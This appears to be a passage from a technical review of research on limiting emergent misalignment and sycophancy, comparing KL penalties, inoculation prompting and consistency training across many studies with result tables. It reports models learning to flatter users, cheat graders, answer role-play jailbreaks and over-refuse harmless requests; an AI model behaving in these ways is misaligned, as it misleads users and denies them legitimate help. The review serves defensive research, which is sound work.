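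| Study | Text under the penalty | Direction of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczér and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | Not specified |
| Yanagisawa and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | Reference to model |
| *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* | Fine-tuning data | Model to reference |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Separate examples of good behavior | Model to reference |
| Riché and colleagues | Neutral instruction-following examples | Model to reference |

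In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, penalizing drift on the fine-tuning data with a KL term helped models trained with one fixed prompt generalize to reworded instructions, but not to harder problems. Training on varied prompts combined with worked reasoning helped with both.

### Harmful advice in four fields

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether the penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and wants to prevent broad misalignment without blocking legitimate uses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each.

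They then asked two sets of questions. The first was the standard general set, where misaligned answers show that the lesson has spread. The second came from the field of the training data, where misaligned answers show that the model learned what the data taught. A good defense keeps the first rate low and the second high. These are the results for the 7B model trained on medical advice:

| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions | Incoherent, general questions |
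|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% | 11.21% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.54% |
| Feature-distance penalty (LDIFS) | 20.21% | 51.27% | 11.08% |
| Preventive steering | 0.17% | 29.67% | 1.88% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 52.47% | 4.75% |
| 5% random safe data | 4.42% | 52.00% | 13.33% |
| 5% selected safe data | 1.48% | 52.35% | 10.62% |

In medical advice, the KL penalty cut broad misalignment by 92% and medical misalignment by almost a third. In the other three fields, it cut broad misalignment by at least 90%, but it also cut misalignment within the field by half or more. In legal advice, for example, broad misalignment fell from 25.29% to 2.21% and legal misalignment from 22.73% to 8.73%.

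Adding selected safe data worked as well as the penalty on general questions and did not weaken the medical lesson. Kaczér and colleagues chose the data by comparing an aligned model's loss on each response with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models. They kept responses to which the misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, because a misaligned model would have to change most to fit them. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset being tested. Many of the top-scoring responses were refusals, which the researchers filtered out because they made the fine-tuned model less coherent.

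On the 32B model, the penalty lowered the rate of misaligned answers to general questions after medical training from 35.42% to 2.50%, while 5% selected data lowered it to 7.89%. The selected data again preserved more of the medical lesson, with 59.20% misaligned answers to medical questions, compared with 37.67% for the penalty. Raising the share of selected data to 20% lowered the general rate to 1.17% and left the medical rate nearly unchanged at 58.80%.

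Most of these scores come from single training runs. Two runs with the KL penalty on the 7B model and legal data, apparently with the same settings, gave general rates of 2.21% and 2.96%, so a gap like the one between 1.58% and 1.48% is too small to interpret.

LDIFS penalizes the squared distance between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, here at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect on the answers to either set of questions, and increasing its weight a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, made no difference. The most likely explanation is that even the largest weight was too small, since a penalty strong enough to constrain the activations would have changed the answers somehow, if only by slowing the model's learning of the medical lesson.

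### How much of the lesson survives

The weight of the KL penalty, unlike that of LDIFS, had a large effect. For the 7B model and medical data, Kaczér and colleagues found:

| λ | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

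At λ = 0.03, the penalty halved the spread and left the lesson intact, so it did more than scale down everything the model learned. At λ = 1, the model learned almost nothing, although under the formula it could still produce a bad token about half the time. Part of the reason may be that a harmful answer needs several unlikely tokens. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.505, the chance of getting all ten is 0.1%, compared with 39% if each has a probability of 0.91.

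The penalty could produce the same pattern merely by slowing training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, early stopping also preserved the lesson without the spread, and lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of task performance. Kaczér and colleagues did not compare their penalty with either method.

### Tasks that contradict the original model

Companies mostly fine-tune models on harmless tasks, and a default penalty would apply to those too. To measure how much the penalty would hinder such training, Kaczér and colleagues invented a task that requires a model to override what it has already learned. The model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose operators may be redefined. At tier 0 the operators have their usual meanings, at tier 1 plus and times swap meanings (so 4 + 2 is 8), and higher tiers redefine more operators.

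| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.82% | 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.00% | 30.00% | 34.30% | 37.68% |
| With KL penalty | 48.20% | 0% | 1.00% | 0% |

With the penalty, the model did no better on the scrambled tiers than one with no training. None of the other defenses had this effect.

The failure was more complete than the formula predicts. At λ = 0.1, the best solution gives each new token a probability of about 0.91, which should be enough to get many answers right. Training may have been too short to reach that solution, since the model saw the data only once. Or the code may have summed the penalty over tokens but averaged the main loss, which would make the real weight far larger than 0.1.

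The penalty did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.60%, and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.55%. The answers are phrases from the passage, so the original model may already have given them reasonable probabilities and scored 0% because it did not answer in the expected form. If so, the task required much less drift than the scrambled arithmetic.

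In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, larger penalty weights reduced accuracy more. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. With a penalty, it reached 87.7% at a weight of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1, averaged over three seeds. Preventive steering, which had worked very well against broad misalignment, lowered accuracy to 38.3% at the strength used in the main experiments. Mixing in 5% safe data or using an inoculation prompt left accuracy at about 91%. This experiment measured only mathematical accuracy, so it gives no evidence on whether the penalty prevents misalignment that arises from reinforcement learning.

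### Three hundred good examples

Azarbal and colleagues put the penalty on separate examples of good behavior instead. They assumed that a developer has only a little such data and can't anticipate every situation in which the model might misbehave. Besides the KL penalty, a penalty on activations and plain mixing, they tried four other ways of using the data:

- Gradient projection removes from each task update the part that lies along the gradient of the loss on the good examples.
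- Direct preference optimization runs alongside the task, with aligned and misaligned responses as the pairs.
- Safe LoRA projects the weight changes onto directions that separate a model with safety training from its untrained base.
- O-LoRA learns the task and the good examples in separate sets of added weights, and keeps the two sets at right angles.

The goal of the medical experiment was to train Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. Mixing in the good examples made its general behavior slightly worse. Giving those examples more weight improved its general behavior, but the model then learned less of the medical lesson. The KL penalty and preference optimization gave the best combinations of good general behavior and learning the medical lesson, and longer training with the KL penalty improved the combination further. Every method still involved some trade-off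 between the two.

The second experiment used the greatest-common-divisor problems that had made a small Gemma model sycophantic. The good examples were about a different subject, with the assistant correcting a user's false claim about a capital city. The KL and activation penalties both looked promising, but gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to sycophancy. This fits the gradient condition, since the projected updates leave the loss on the good examples unchanged to first order. The results varied so much across six seeds that the ranking is only suggestive.

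The good examples protected the model mostly on related subjects. Only examples about common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about common divisors. A developer who penalizes drift on a few convenient prompts may therefore miss the prompts where the model is most likely to change, which are those closest to the training task.

Azarbal and colleagues studied this dependence in a toy task that tested only data mixing. They taught a small Gemma model to name a color based on a trigger word and the position of a point. The trigger words came from seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions and random strings. Once the model's accuracy was perfect, they reversed the rule for positive emotions alone, and accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

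Adding examples with one trigger word from another category usually repaired the model's answers for that word and little else. Random strings were an exception, since adding one restored much of the accuracy on unseen strings. Adding five words from one category began to repair answers in other categories too. Answers for negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one with the new rule, recovered most slowly. In this task, at least, behavior was hardest to protect where the model distinguished it least well from the lesson.

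### Why the studies disagree about mixing

Mixing in random safe data cut broad misalignment by more than three quarters in Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment, but had no useful effect in Azarbal and colleagues'. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since Kaczér and colleagues used 270 examples (5% of 5,400) and Azarbal and colleagues used about 300.

The quality of the examples is a better explanation. Azarbal and colleagues took theirs from a set of response pairs, and they acknowledge that some preferred responses were good only compared with the alternative. A more diverse safety dataset worked better in the same setup. Kaczér and colleagues drew on harmless requests from many fields.

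The scoring may matter too, since Azarbal and colleagues used a cut-off of 80, much stricter than the usual 30 that Kaczér and colleagues used. A defense that removed the worst answers but left many mediocre ones would look successful with a cut-off of 30 and useless with a cut-off of 80. The studies also used different models and judges, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

Response length is another reason for caution about good results from small amounts of safe data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between misalignment and good behavior.

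### Is the penalty just another way to add data?

A commenter on Azarbal and colleagues' post was surprised that the KL penalty and mixing in good examples gave such different results. The commenter argued that if the reference model had written the good examples, the penalty would act like mixing in a larger share of them.

The algebra supports this for the reference-to-model direction. The average cross-entropy on responses sampled from r is

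$$-\sum_y r(y)\log p(y) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)} - \sum_y r(y)\log r(y).$$

The first term on the right is the KL penalty. The second is the entropy of r, which training can't change, so the two methods have the same gradient on average when they use the same prompts and weight. Azarbal and colleagues measured the divergence in the other direction, but the two directions give similar values when the model has not drifted far.

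Azarbal and colleagues replied that the reference model had not written their examples. Suppose it gives two acceptable words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the example uses the second. Cross-entropy pushes the probability of the second word toward 1, so the model learns the style of these examples. The KL penalty pushes that probability back toward 0.3. The penalty also uses each response only to compare the two models' word probabilities, so a mediocre response does little harm.

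Even if the reference model writes the examples, they provide a noisier signal than the penalty because each response contains only one word at each position, while the penalty compares the probabilities of all possible words. With only 300 examples, a model could memorize the sampled words without preserving the distribution they came from.

Azarbal and colleagues agreed that repeating the experiment with sampled responses would be worthwhile. Kaczér and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the original model wrote new responses to randomly chosen safe prompts. With 5% of such data, broad misalignment after medical training was 4.50% on the 7B model, compared with 4.42% with the dataset's own responses. On the 32B model, the figures were 11.38% and 11.33%. The sampled responses did make the models more coherent. On the 7B model, incoherent answers fell from 13.33% to 9.17%.

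In this setting, who wrote the safe responses hardly affected the spread of misalignment. This makes style a less convincing explanation for the gap that Azarbal and colleagues found, and the poor quality of their examples a more convincing one. Answering the objection directly would require comparing a KL penalty with sampled responses on the same prompts and at the same weight, which neither study did.

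### When the wanted trait also spreads

The KL penalty did much worse when Riché and colleagues wanted one trait to generalize and another not to. Across their nine setups, it had the worst overall results of the four established methods they tried, even with the best penalty weight for each setup. They penalized drift on text that showed neither trait, usually 1,000 general instruction-following examples.

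This may be because, under the formula for one prompt, the best solution on neutral prompts is to answer exactly as the reference model would. If a developer wants a model to answer everything in French without becoming misaligned, the penalty still favors answering ordinary questions in English, as the reference model would.

Yanagisawa and colleagues ran almost the reverse experiment, in which French was the unwanted trait. They trained a small Qwen model on math solutions that a teacher model had written in French, then asked it questions in English. They used a KL penalty on the training data and varied its timing over three epochs, or passes through the data.

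| Penalty | Answers in French, average over training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Full in the first epoch, then fading to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

When the penalty applied only in the first epoch, the model gained almost as much mathematical skill as it did with no penalty, and it still mostly answered in English. This may be because the penalty falls heavily on the choice of language at the start of an answer. After a few French words, the reference model also gives French a high probability, so continuing the solution in French adds little penalty.

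The timing result is harder to explain. Once λ drops to zero, the formula gives p = q, so two more epochs of French solutions should have brought the French answers back. Early training may determine which of several ways of fitting the data the model learns, which would be consistent with the underspecification argument. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

The comparison also overstates the advantage of an early penalty. The French percentages are averages over the whole run, so a penalty in the last epoch can't reduce the number of French answers in the first two. But averaging doesn't explain why the late penalty also led to lower mathematical accuracy.

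Most of their other experiments concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. A teacher model told to love a certain animal wrote solutions to math problems, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining solutions raised the probability that a student model would name that animal as its favorite by 3.32 percentage points, averaged over five models. The fading penalty reduced this increase to 0.85 points, while the average gain in math accuracy fell only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2. The loss in accuracy varied between models, and Llama-3-8B's gain was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty.

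Early stopping did not prevent the trait from spreading in these experiments, so the penalty had an effect that shorter training did not. It is unknown whether this holds for misalignment, because when Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit misalignment the same way, their models did not reliably acquire it.

### Inoculation prompting

If a drift penalty fails because it restricts good and bad changes alike, an alternative is to name the bad change in an instruction at the start of each training example. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) test this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers in capitalized Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." On unrelated prompts without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model often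 answered in Spanish but rarely in capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. The cross-entropy gradient supports this idea. Training pushes up a token's score in proportion to the token's frequency in the data minus the probability the model gives it. If the data always use a token that the model gives a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. A KL penalty doesn't reduce this initial push, because its gradient is zero until the model starts to drift.

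Wichers and colleagues found similar selectivity in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), using responses that were both playful and brief. A model trained with an instruction to be brief became almost as playful as one trained without it, but hardly any briefer.

The same method works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how they are graded, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. The wording had to describe the problem. With insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similar one that only mentioned writing code did not.

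Kaczér and colleagues had less success with a nearly identical instruction. On the 7B model, it only halved broad misalignment from medical advice. On the 32B model, it lowered the rate from 35.42% to 5.79%, but misaligned answers to medical questions also fell, from 64.33% to 44.59%. Riché and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from a production system, a 75–90% reduction in the misalignment that arose when a model learned to cheat its graders during reinforcement learning.

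The method depends on the model being able and willing to follow the instruction. In Riché and colleagues' tests, it failed to suppress hate speech because the safety-trained model refused to produce any when told to. It also failed to stop a model from learning a cipher that the model could not yet use. During reinforcement learning, the instruction can also make the model try the unwanted behavior more often. And a model that seems well behaved without the instruction may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the instruction.

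## Does training for the same response across prompts carry over to new prompts?

Sycophancy often appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue, as does the misbehavior that an inoculation prompt can leave behind. For example, a model may correctly choose B when asked whether (A) Venus or (B) Mercury is closest to the Sun, but choose A if the user begins with "I think it's A." Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the prompt with the cue, here the user's opinion, as it already responds to the prompt without it. This is the helpful invariance from the two-feature example, in which the user's belief should not affect the output.

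### Copying the plain-prompt answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, known as BCT. The model first answers the plain question and gives its reasoning. The developer then adds the user's opinion to the question, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give its earlier response to the new prompt. If x is the plain prompt, x̃ the prompt with the cue and θ₀ the model's original parameters, the loss is

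$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and only the pairing of prompt and response is new. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer to any question. Chua and colleagues randomly chose which answer the user suggests, so the user was sometimes right and the training didn't push the model to contradict people.

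They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 of these pairs, mixed with 10,000 general instructions that the same model had answered. They then compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer with and without the cue. On questions from datasets not used in training, a user's suggestion raised that rate by 23 percentage points before BCT and by 3 points after it. The suggestion still raised the rate by 16 points in a control model trained on its own plain answers to plain questions. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, going from 62.9% originally to 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% for the control.

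### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which applies the same idea inside the network. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here h is the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The loss is the squared distance between the two prompts' activations at token position t and layer l, averaged over positions and layers. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the plain-prompt activations as fixed, so training adjusts only the activations for the prompt with the cue. Without it, the model might reduce the loss by becoming more sycophantic on plain prompts.

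When Irpan and colleagues applied the loss at all token positions, training became unstable, so they restricted it to the longest run of tokens that both prompts share at the end. In the planet example, the opinion comes first, so the shared ending is the whole question. The question's activations still differ between the prompts because the opinion precedes it in only one of them. If the cue comes last, the prompts share only a few closing tokens, and the loss applies to far fewer positions.

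Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its activations on each prompt with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single middle layer raised the rate to only 65%.

The 86% is probably close to the maximum. The model answers 61% of the plain questions correctly, so if its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would choose any particular one 13% of the time without being prompted to. That would put the maximum at about 87%. ACT training reached 64%, about two fifths of the way from the original rate to the rate with overwriting. It may have fallen short partly because it was restricted to the shared ending, while the overwriting covered the entire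 prompt.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier model at the time, on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. The questions came from the ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard datasets. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with and without a user's suggestion.

There were two baselines. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), with the plain-prompt response as the preferred one and the response to the cue as the rejected one. The other was supervised fine-tuning on stale data, meaning responses from an older model, in this case GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which the model avoided sycophancy, then its accuracy on unmodified MMLU:

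| Model | Original | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
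| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the three larger Gemma models, ACT and BCT both gained 10 to 12 points without lowering MMLU scores. The gains on Gemini were much smaller, with 3.2 points for BCT and only 0.7 for ACT, and ACT's gain is within the margin of error. Gemini had some room to improve, though less than the Gemma models. By the same reasoning as for Gemma 2 2B, a Gemini model that ignored users' suggestions entirely would score about 97%.

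*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between the methods. Across five open models, ACT removed 96% of the effect of a suggested answer on held-out questions, and BCT removed 22%. BCT may have been undertrained, since the setup trained only a small set of added weights for one pass over 4,000 prompts. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

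### Results on jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for example as role-play, so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. Here the plain prompt is the undisguised request, and the response to copy is a refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in disguised form, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

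They measured attack success on a set of harmful requests called ClearHarm, and checked for excessive caution with harmless requests from WildJailbreak that merely look dangerous. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model | Original | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 95.2 | not run | 2.2 / 88.6 | 16.9 / 93.3 | 2.1 / 92.2 |
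| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 93.3 | not run | 1.8 / 88.5 | 13.5 / 95.2 | 3.5 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 98.1 | 3.9 / 81.9 | 20.8 / 91.4 | 72.4 / 100.0 | 33.7 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 97.1 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 5.6 / 76.2 | 56.3 / 100.0 | 11.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 98.1 | 11.2 / 87.5 | 3.5 / 63.8 | 52.2 / 95.2 | 2.9 / 73.1 |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT did, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Gemini's results were similar on a second pair of test sets. BCT cut attack success from 47.2% to 8.4% and the share of harmless requests answered from 89.5% to 77.9%, while ACT cut them to 24.0% and 81.4%. The harmless sets contain only 105 and 86 requests, so small differences in the share answered mean little. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix the excess refusals, but they did not try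 it.

The two methods seem to change the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the two prompts' activations, even as it made the outputs more alike. ACT reduced that distance but barely changed the BCT loss. Gautam and colleagues also found that, in the smaller Gemma 3 model, BCT's average change to the activations was almost unrelated to ACT's at a middle layer and partly opposed to it at a deeper one.

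Combining BCT and ACT, which work through different mechanisms, did not improve on BCT alone in the one test that used ACT as an auxiliary loss. Averaged over both pairs of test sets, attacks on Gemini succeeded 5.7% of the time with BCT alone and 6.6% with both, and the model answered about 75% of harmless requests either way. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient swamped ACT's, which had a weight of only 0.0001. In nearly all the other experiments, the consistency loss was the whole objective or shared training with ordinary instruction data, so they provide little evidence about how it would interact with a main loss that works against it.

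### Stale training data

One argument for training on the model's own responses is that fixed datasets go out of date. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The developer may change the guidelines for how a model should respond, so that training on old examples teaches the old policy. Or the examples may come from a weaker model, so that training on them makes a stronger one worse. Fresh responses avoid the first problem if the model already follows the new guidelines on plain prompts.

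The evidence on the second problem is mixed. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5's responses lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic. In the jailbreak experiments, however, the stale responses came from the previous generation of the same model family, and they often worked well. On Gemma 3 4B, training on them reduced successful attacks to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. On Gemini, the model trained on them answered more harmless requests than the one trained with BCT. All three models scored lower on MMLU after this training than after BCT, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Stale responses may therefore be a serious problem only when they come from a much weaker model.

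### Training on the model's own mistakes

BCT's targets are fresh when training begins, but they stay fixed while the model changes. They also show only good responses. If the model starts a response with "Since you think it's A", BCT contains no example of how to continue from there. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by having the model write a new response to the prompt with the cue at every step. The reference model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores each token of that response. The score for token t is

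$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Training lowers δ. If the model writes "Since you think", δ is large because the reference model's prompt contains no opinion, so it gives those words a very low probability. Training therefore makes the model less likely to write them.

The sum of these scores, averaged over responses, is the KL penalty in the model-to-reference direction, except that the reference model is given a different prompt. BCT trains on the reference model's own samples, which corresponds to the opposite direction. The two methods therefore have the same ideal solution, in which the model responds the same way to both prompts, but they train on different responses.

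Han and colleagues compared the supervised and on-policy versions on three open models, Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. On average, the models chose a wrong answer that the user had suggested 15.4% of the time before this training, 11.2% after the supervised version and 8.1% after the on-policy version. The models sometimes choose the same wrong answer without any suggestion, and subtracting those cases leaves a sycophancy effect of 9.7 points originally, 5.5 after supervised training and 2.4 after on-policy training. However, the on-policy version used more computation, with four responses per prompt instead of one stored response per question.

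For jailbreaks, both versions stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. To make the test harder, the researchers trained a separate model to attack each defended model and refine its attempts, then tested it on 83 harmful requests that neither the attacker nor the defended model had trained on. Han and colleagues report that the on-policy version resisted about 99% of these and the supervised version 87%, although their detailed results average 99.6% and 90.4%. The whole gap comes from the two Qwen models, where the supervised version failed on 16.9% and 12.0% of the requests, while both versions resisted all of them on gpt-oss-20b.

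The supervised version's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b came at a high price, as tests of general ability show:

| Model and test | Original | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, graduate-level science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, graduate-level science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
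| Qwen3-4B, instruction-following | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |

Han and colleagues also highlight a 28-point drop on MATH-500 that the on-policy version largely avoids, which matters because a model that can no longer do mathematics is not a useful benchmark for safety. The figure probably comes from the sycophancy experiment on gpt-oss-20b, where supervised training lowered scores on three tests by 15 to 35 points and on-policy training lowered them by about 7 at most. But on-policy training doesn't always prevent the loss. Qwen3-8B lost more than 20 points in mathematics with either version of the jailbreak training. The supervised runs there also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the settings may account for some of the damage.

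### New wording and new cues

Most of these tests are closer to the training data than they first appear. Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy test has new questions, but the cue is still a user who suggests an answer to a multiple-choice question. Han and colleagues' test keeps the same format and adds new phrasings, such as "My intuition is telling me it's" followed by an option. Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak tests mix disguises the model saw in training with unseen ones, and their scores don't separate the two. The trained attacker is a stronger test because it adapts to the defense, though it learned from examples of the same role-play style. These results show that the training carries over to new content and wording, which is useful, but they don't show that the model has learned to ignore irrelevant pressure in general.

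Chua and colleagues tested that directly. They trained only on users' suggestions, then tried eight other cues that push a model toward a wrong answer. The figures show how many percentage points each cue added to the rate of biased answers:

| Cue | Original | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
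| Black squares mark the answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact points to an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Examples judge bets by how they turned out | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer placed in its own turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight new cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

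The training transferred to cues of a different kind. Their average effect fell by 37%, and the control accounts for only about a third of that fall. The variety of the training data mattered a great deal, since the effect of new cues fell by only 20% when training used a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of dozens.

The transfer also had limits. The order of the responses mattered as much as before, perhaps because there is no added text for the model to ignore. BCT also did not make answers more stable across rewordings of the same question. They varied slightly more than the original model's answers, and exactly as much as the control's.

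Later experiments found weaker transfer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Africa and others, 2026) trained two open models to resist arguments for wrong answers. On the smaller GPT-OSS model, BCT had no statistically detectable effect when results were averaged across the new cues. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), all four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue, but transfer to five others depended on the method and the model. BCT reduced the effect of most other cues in that study, but it made both models more likely to accept an argument for a wrong answer. Chua and colleagues had also found little improvement on arguments. They suggest that arguments differ from other cues because they give the model flawed reasoning to copy.

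The gap between results on old and new tests was widest in Gautam and colleagues' work. ACT almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, but it lowered the average rate on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic only from 90% to 80%, where 50% means no sycophancy. BCT lowered the average to 78%, but almost all of that improvement came from Gemma 3 27B, whose rate fell from 92% to 46%. On the other four models, BCT lowered the rate by 5 points or less.

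Training on one kind of failure can also affect another. On the same Gemma model, BCT with jailbreak data cut the effect of a user's suggestion by 58%, even though it did not reduce successful jailbreaks. Training the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its work raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. These results come from a single model, but they are what we would expect from underspecification, because the training pairs show which responses should agree but not why.

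Han and colleagues' third experiment gives more encouraging evidence. The reference model's instructions included a relevant safety fact, such as the need for ventilation around dry ice, and the trained model learned to respond as if its own instructions included that fact. Training covered medicine, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test covered animals, children and the outdoors. On-policy training led models to raise the right safety concerns more often than supervised training did for two of three models, and matched it for the third.

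Consistency training can also fix the weakness of inoculation prompting. Gautam and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while fine-tuning three models on reckless advice about extreme sports. The models behaved well without the instruction, but gave misaligned answers 29–40% of the time with it. BCT on fewer than 200 of the models' own good responses brought those rates close to zero, while training on ordinary instructions helped only partly. Reworded and indirect versions of the instruction also lost most of their effect, producing misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. With medical and financial advice, a blunt request to be malicious still produced some misaligned answers.

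### When the plain answer is not the best one

All these methods assume that the model's response to the plain prompt is the one to copy. For factual questions, this limits how much accuracy can improve and can also lower it. Suppose a model is right on 70% of plain questions, 50% when the user suggests a wrong answer and 95% when the user suggests the right one. Perfect consistency would make it right 70% of the time in every case. If users' suggestions are right more than about 44% of the time, the model's overall accuracy on questions with suggestions falls.

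Tests in which the user is always wrong can't reveal this drawback. They also can't distinguish a model that ignores suggestions from one that has learned to avoid whatever the user suggests. This avoidance is a greater risk when the user is also wrong in every training pair, as in Han and colleagues' data. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* reports that, with a few exceptions, the methods did not make models favor correct cues over incorrect ones. Chua and colleagues found a related side effect, a drop in accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake exactly.

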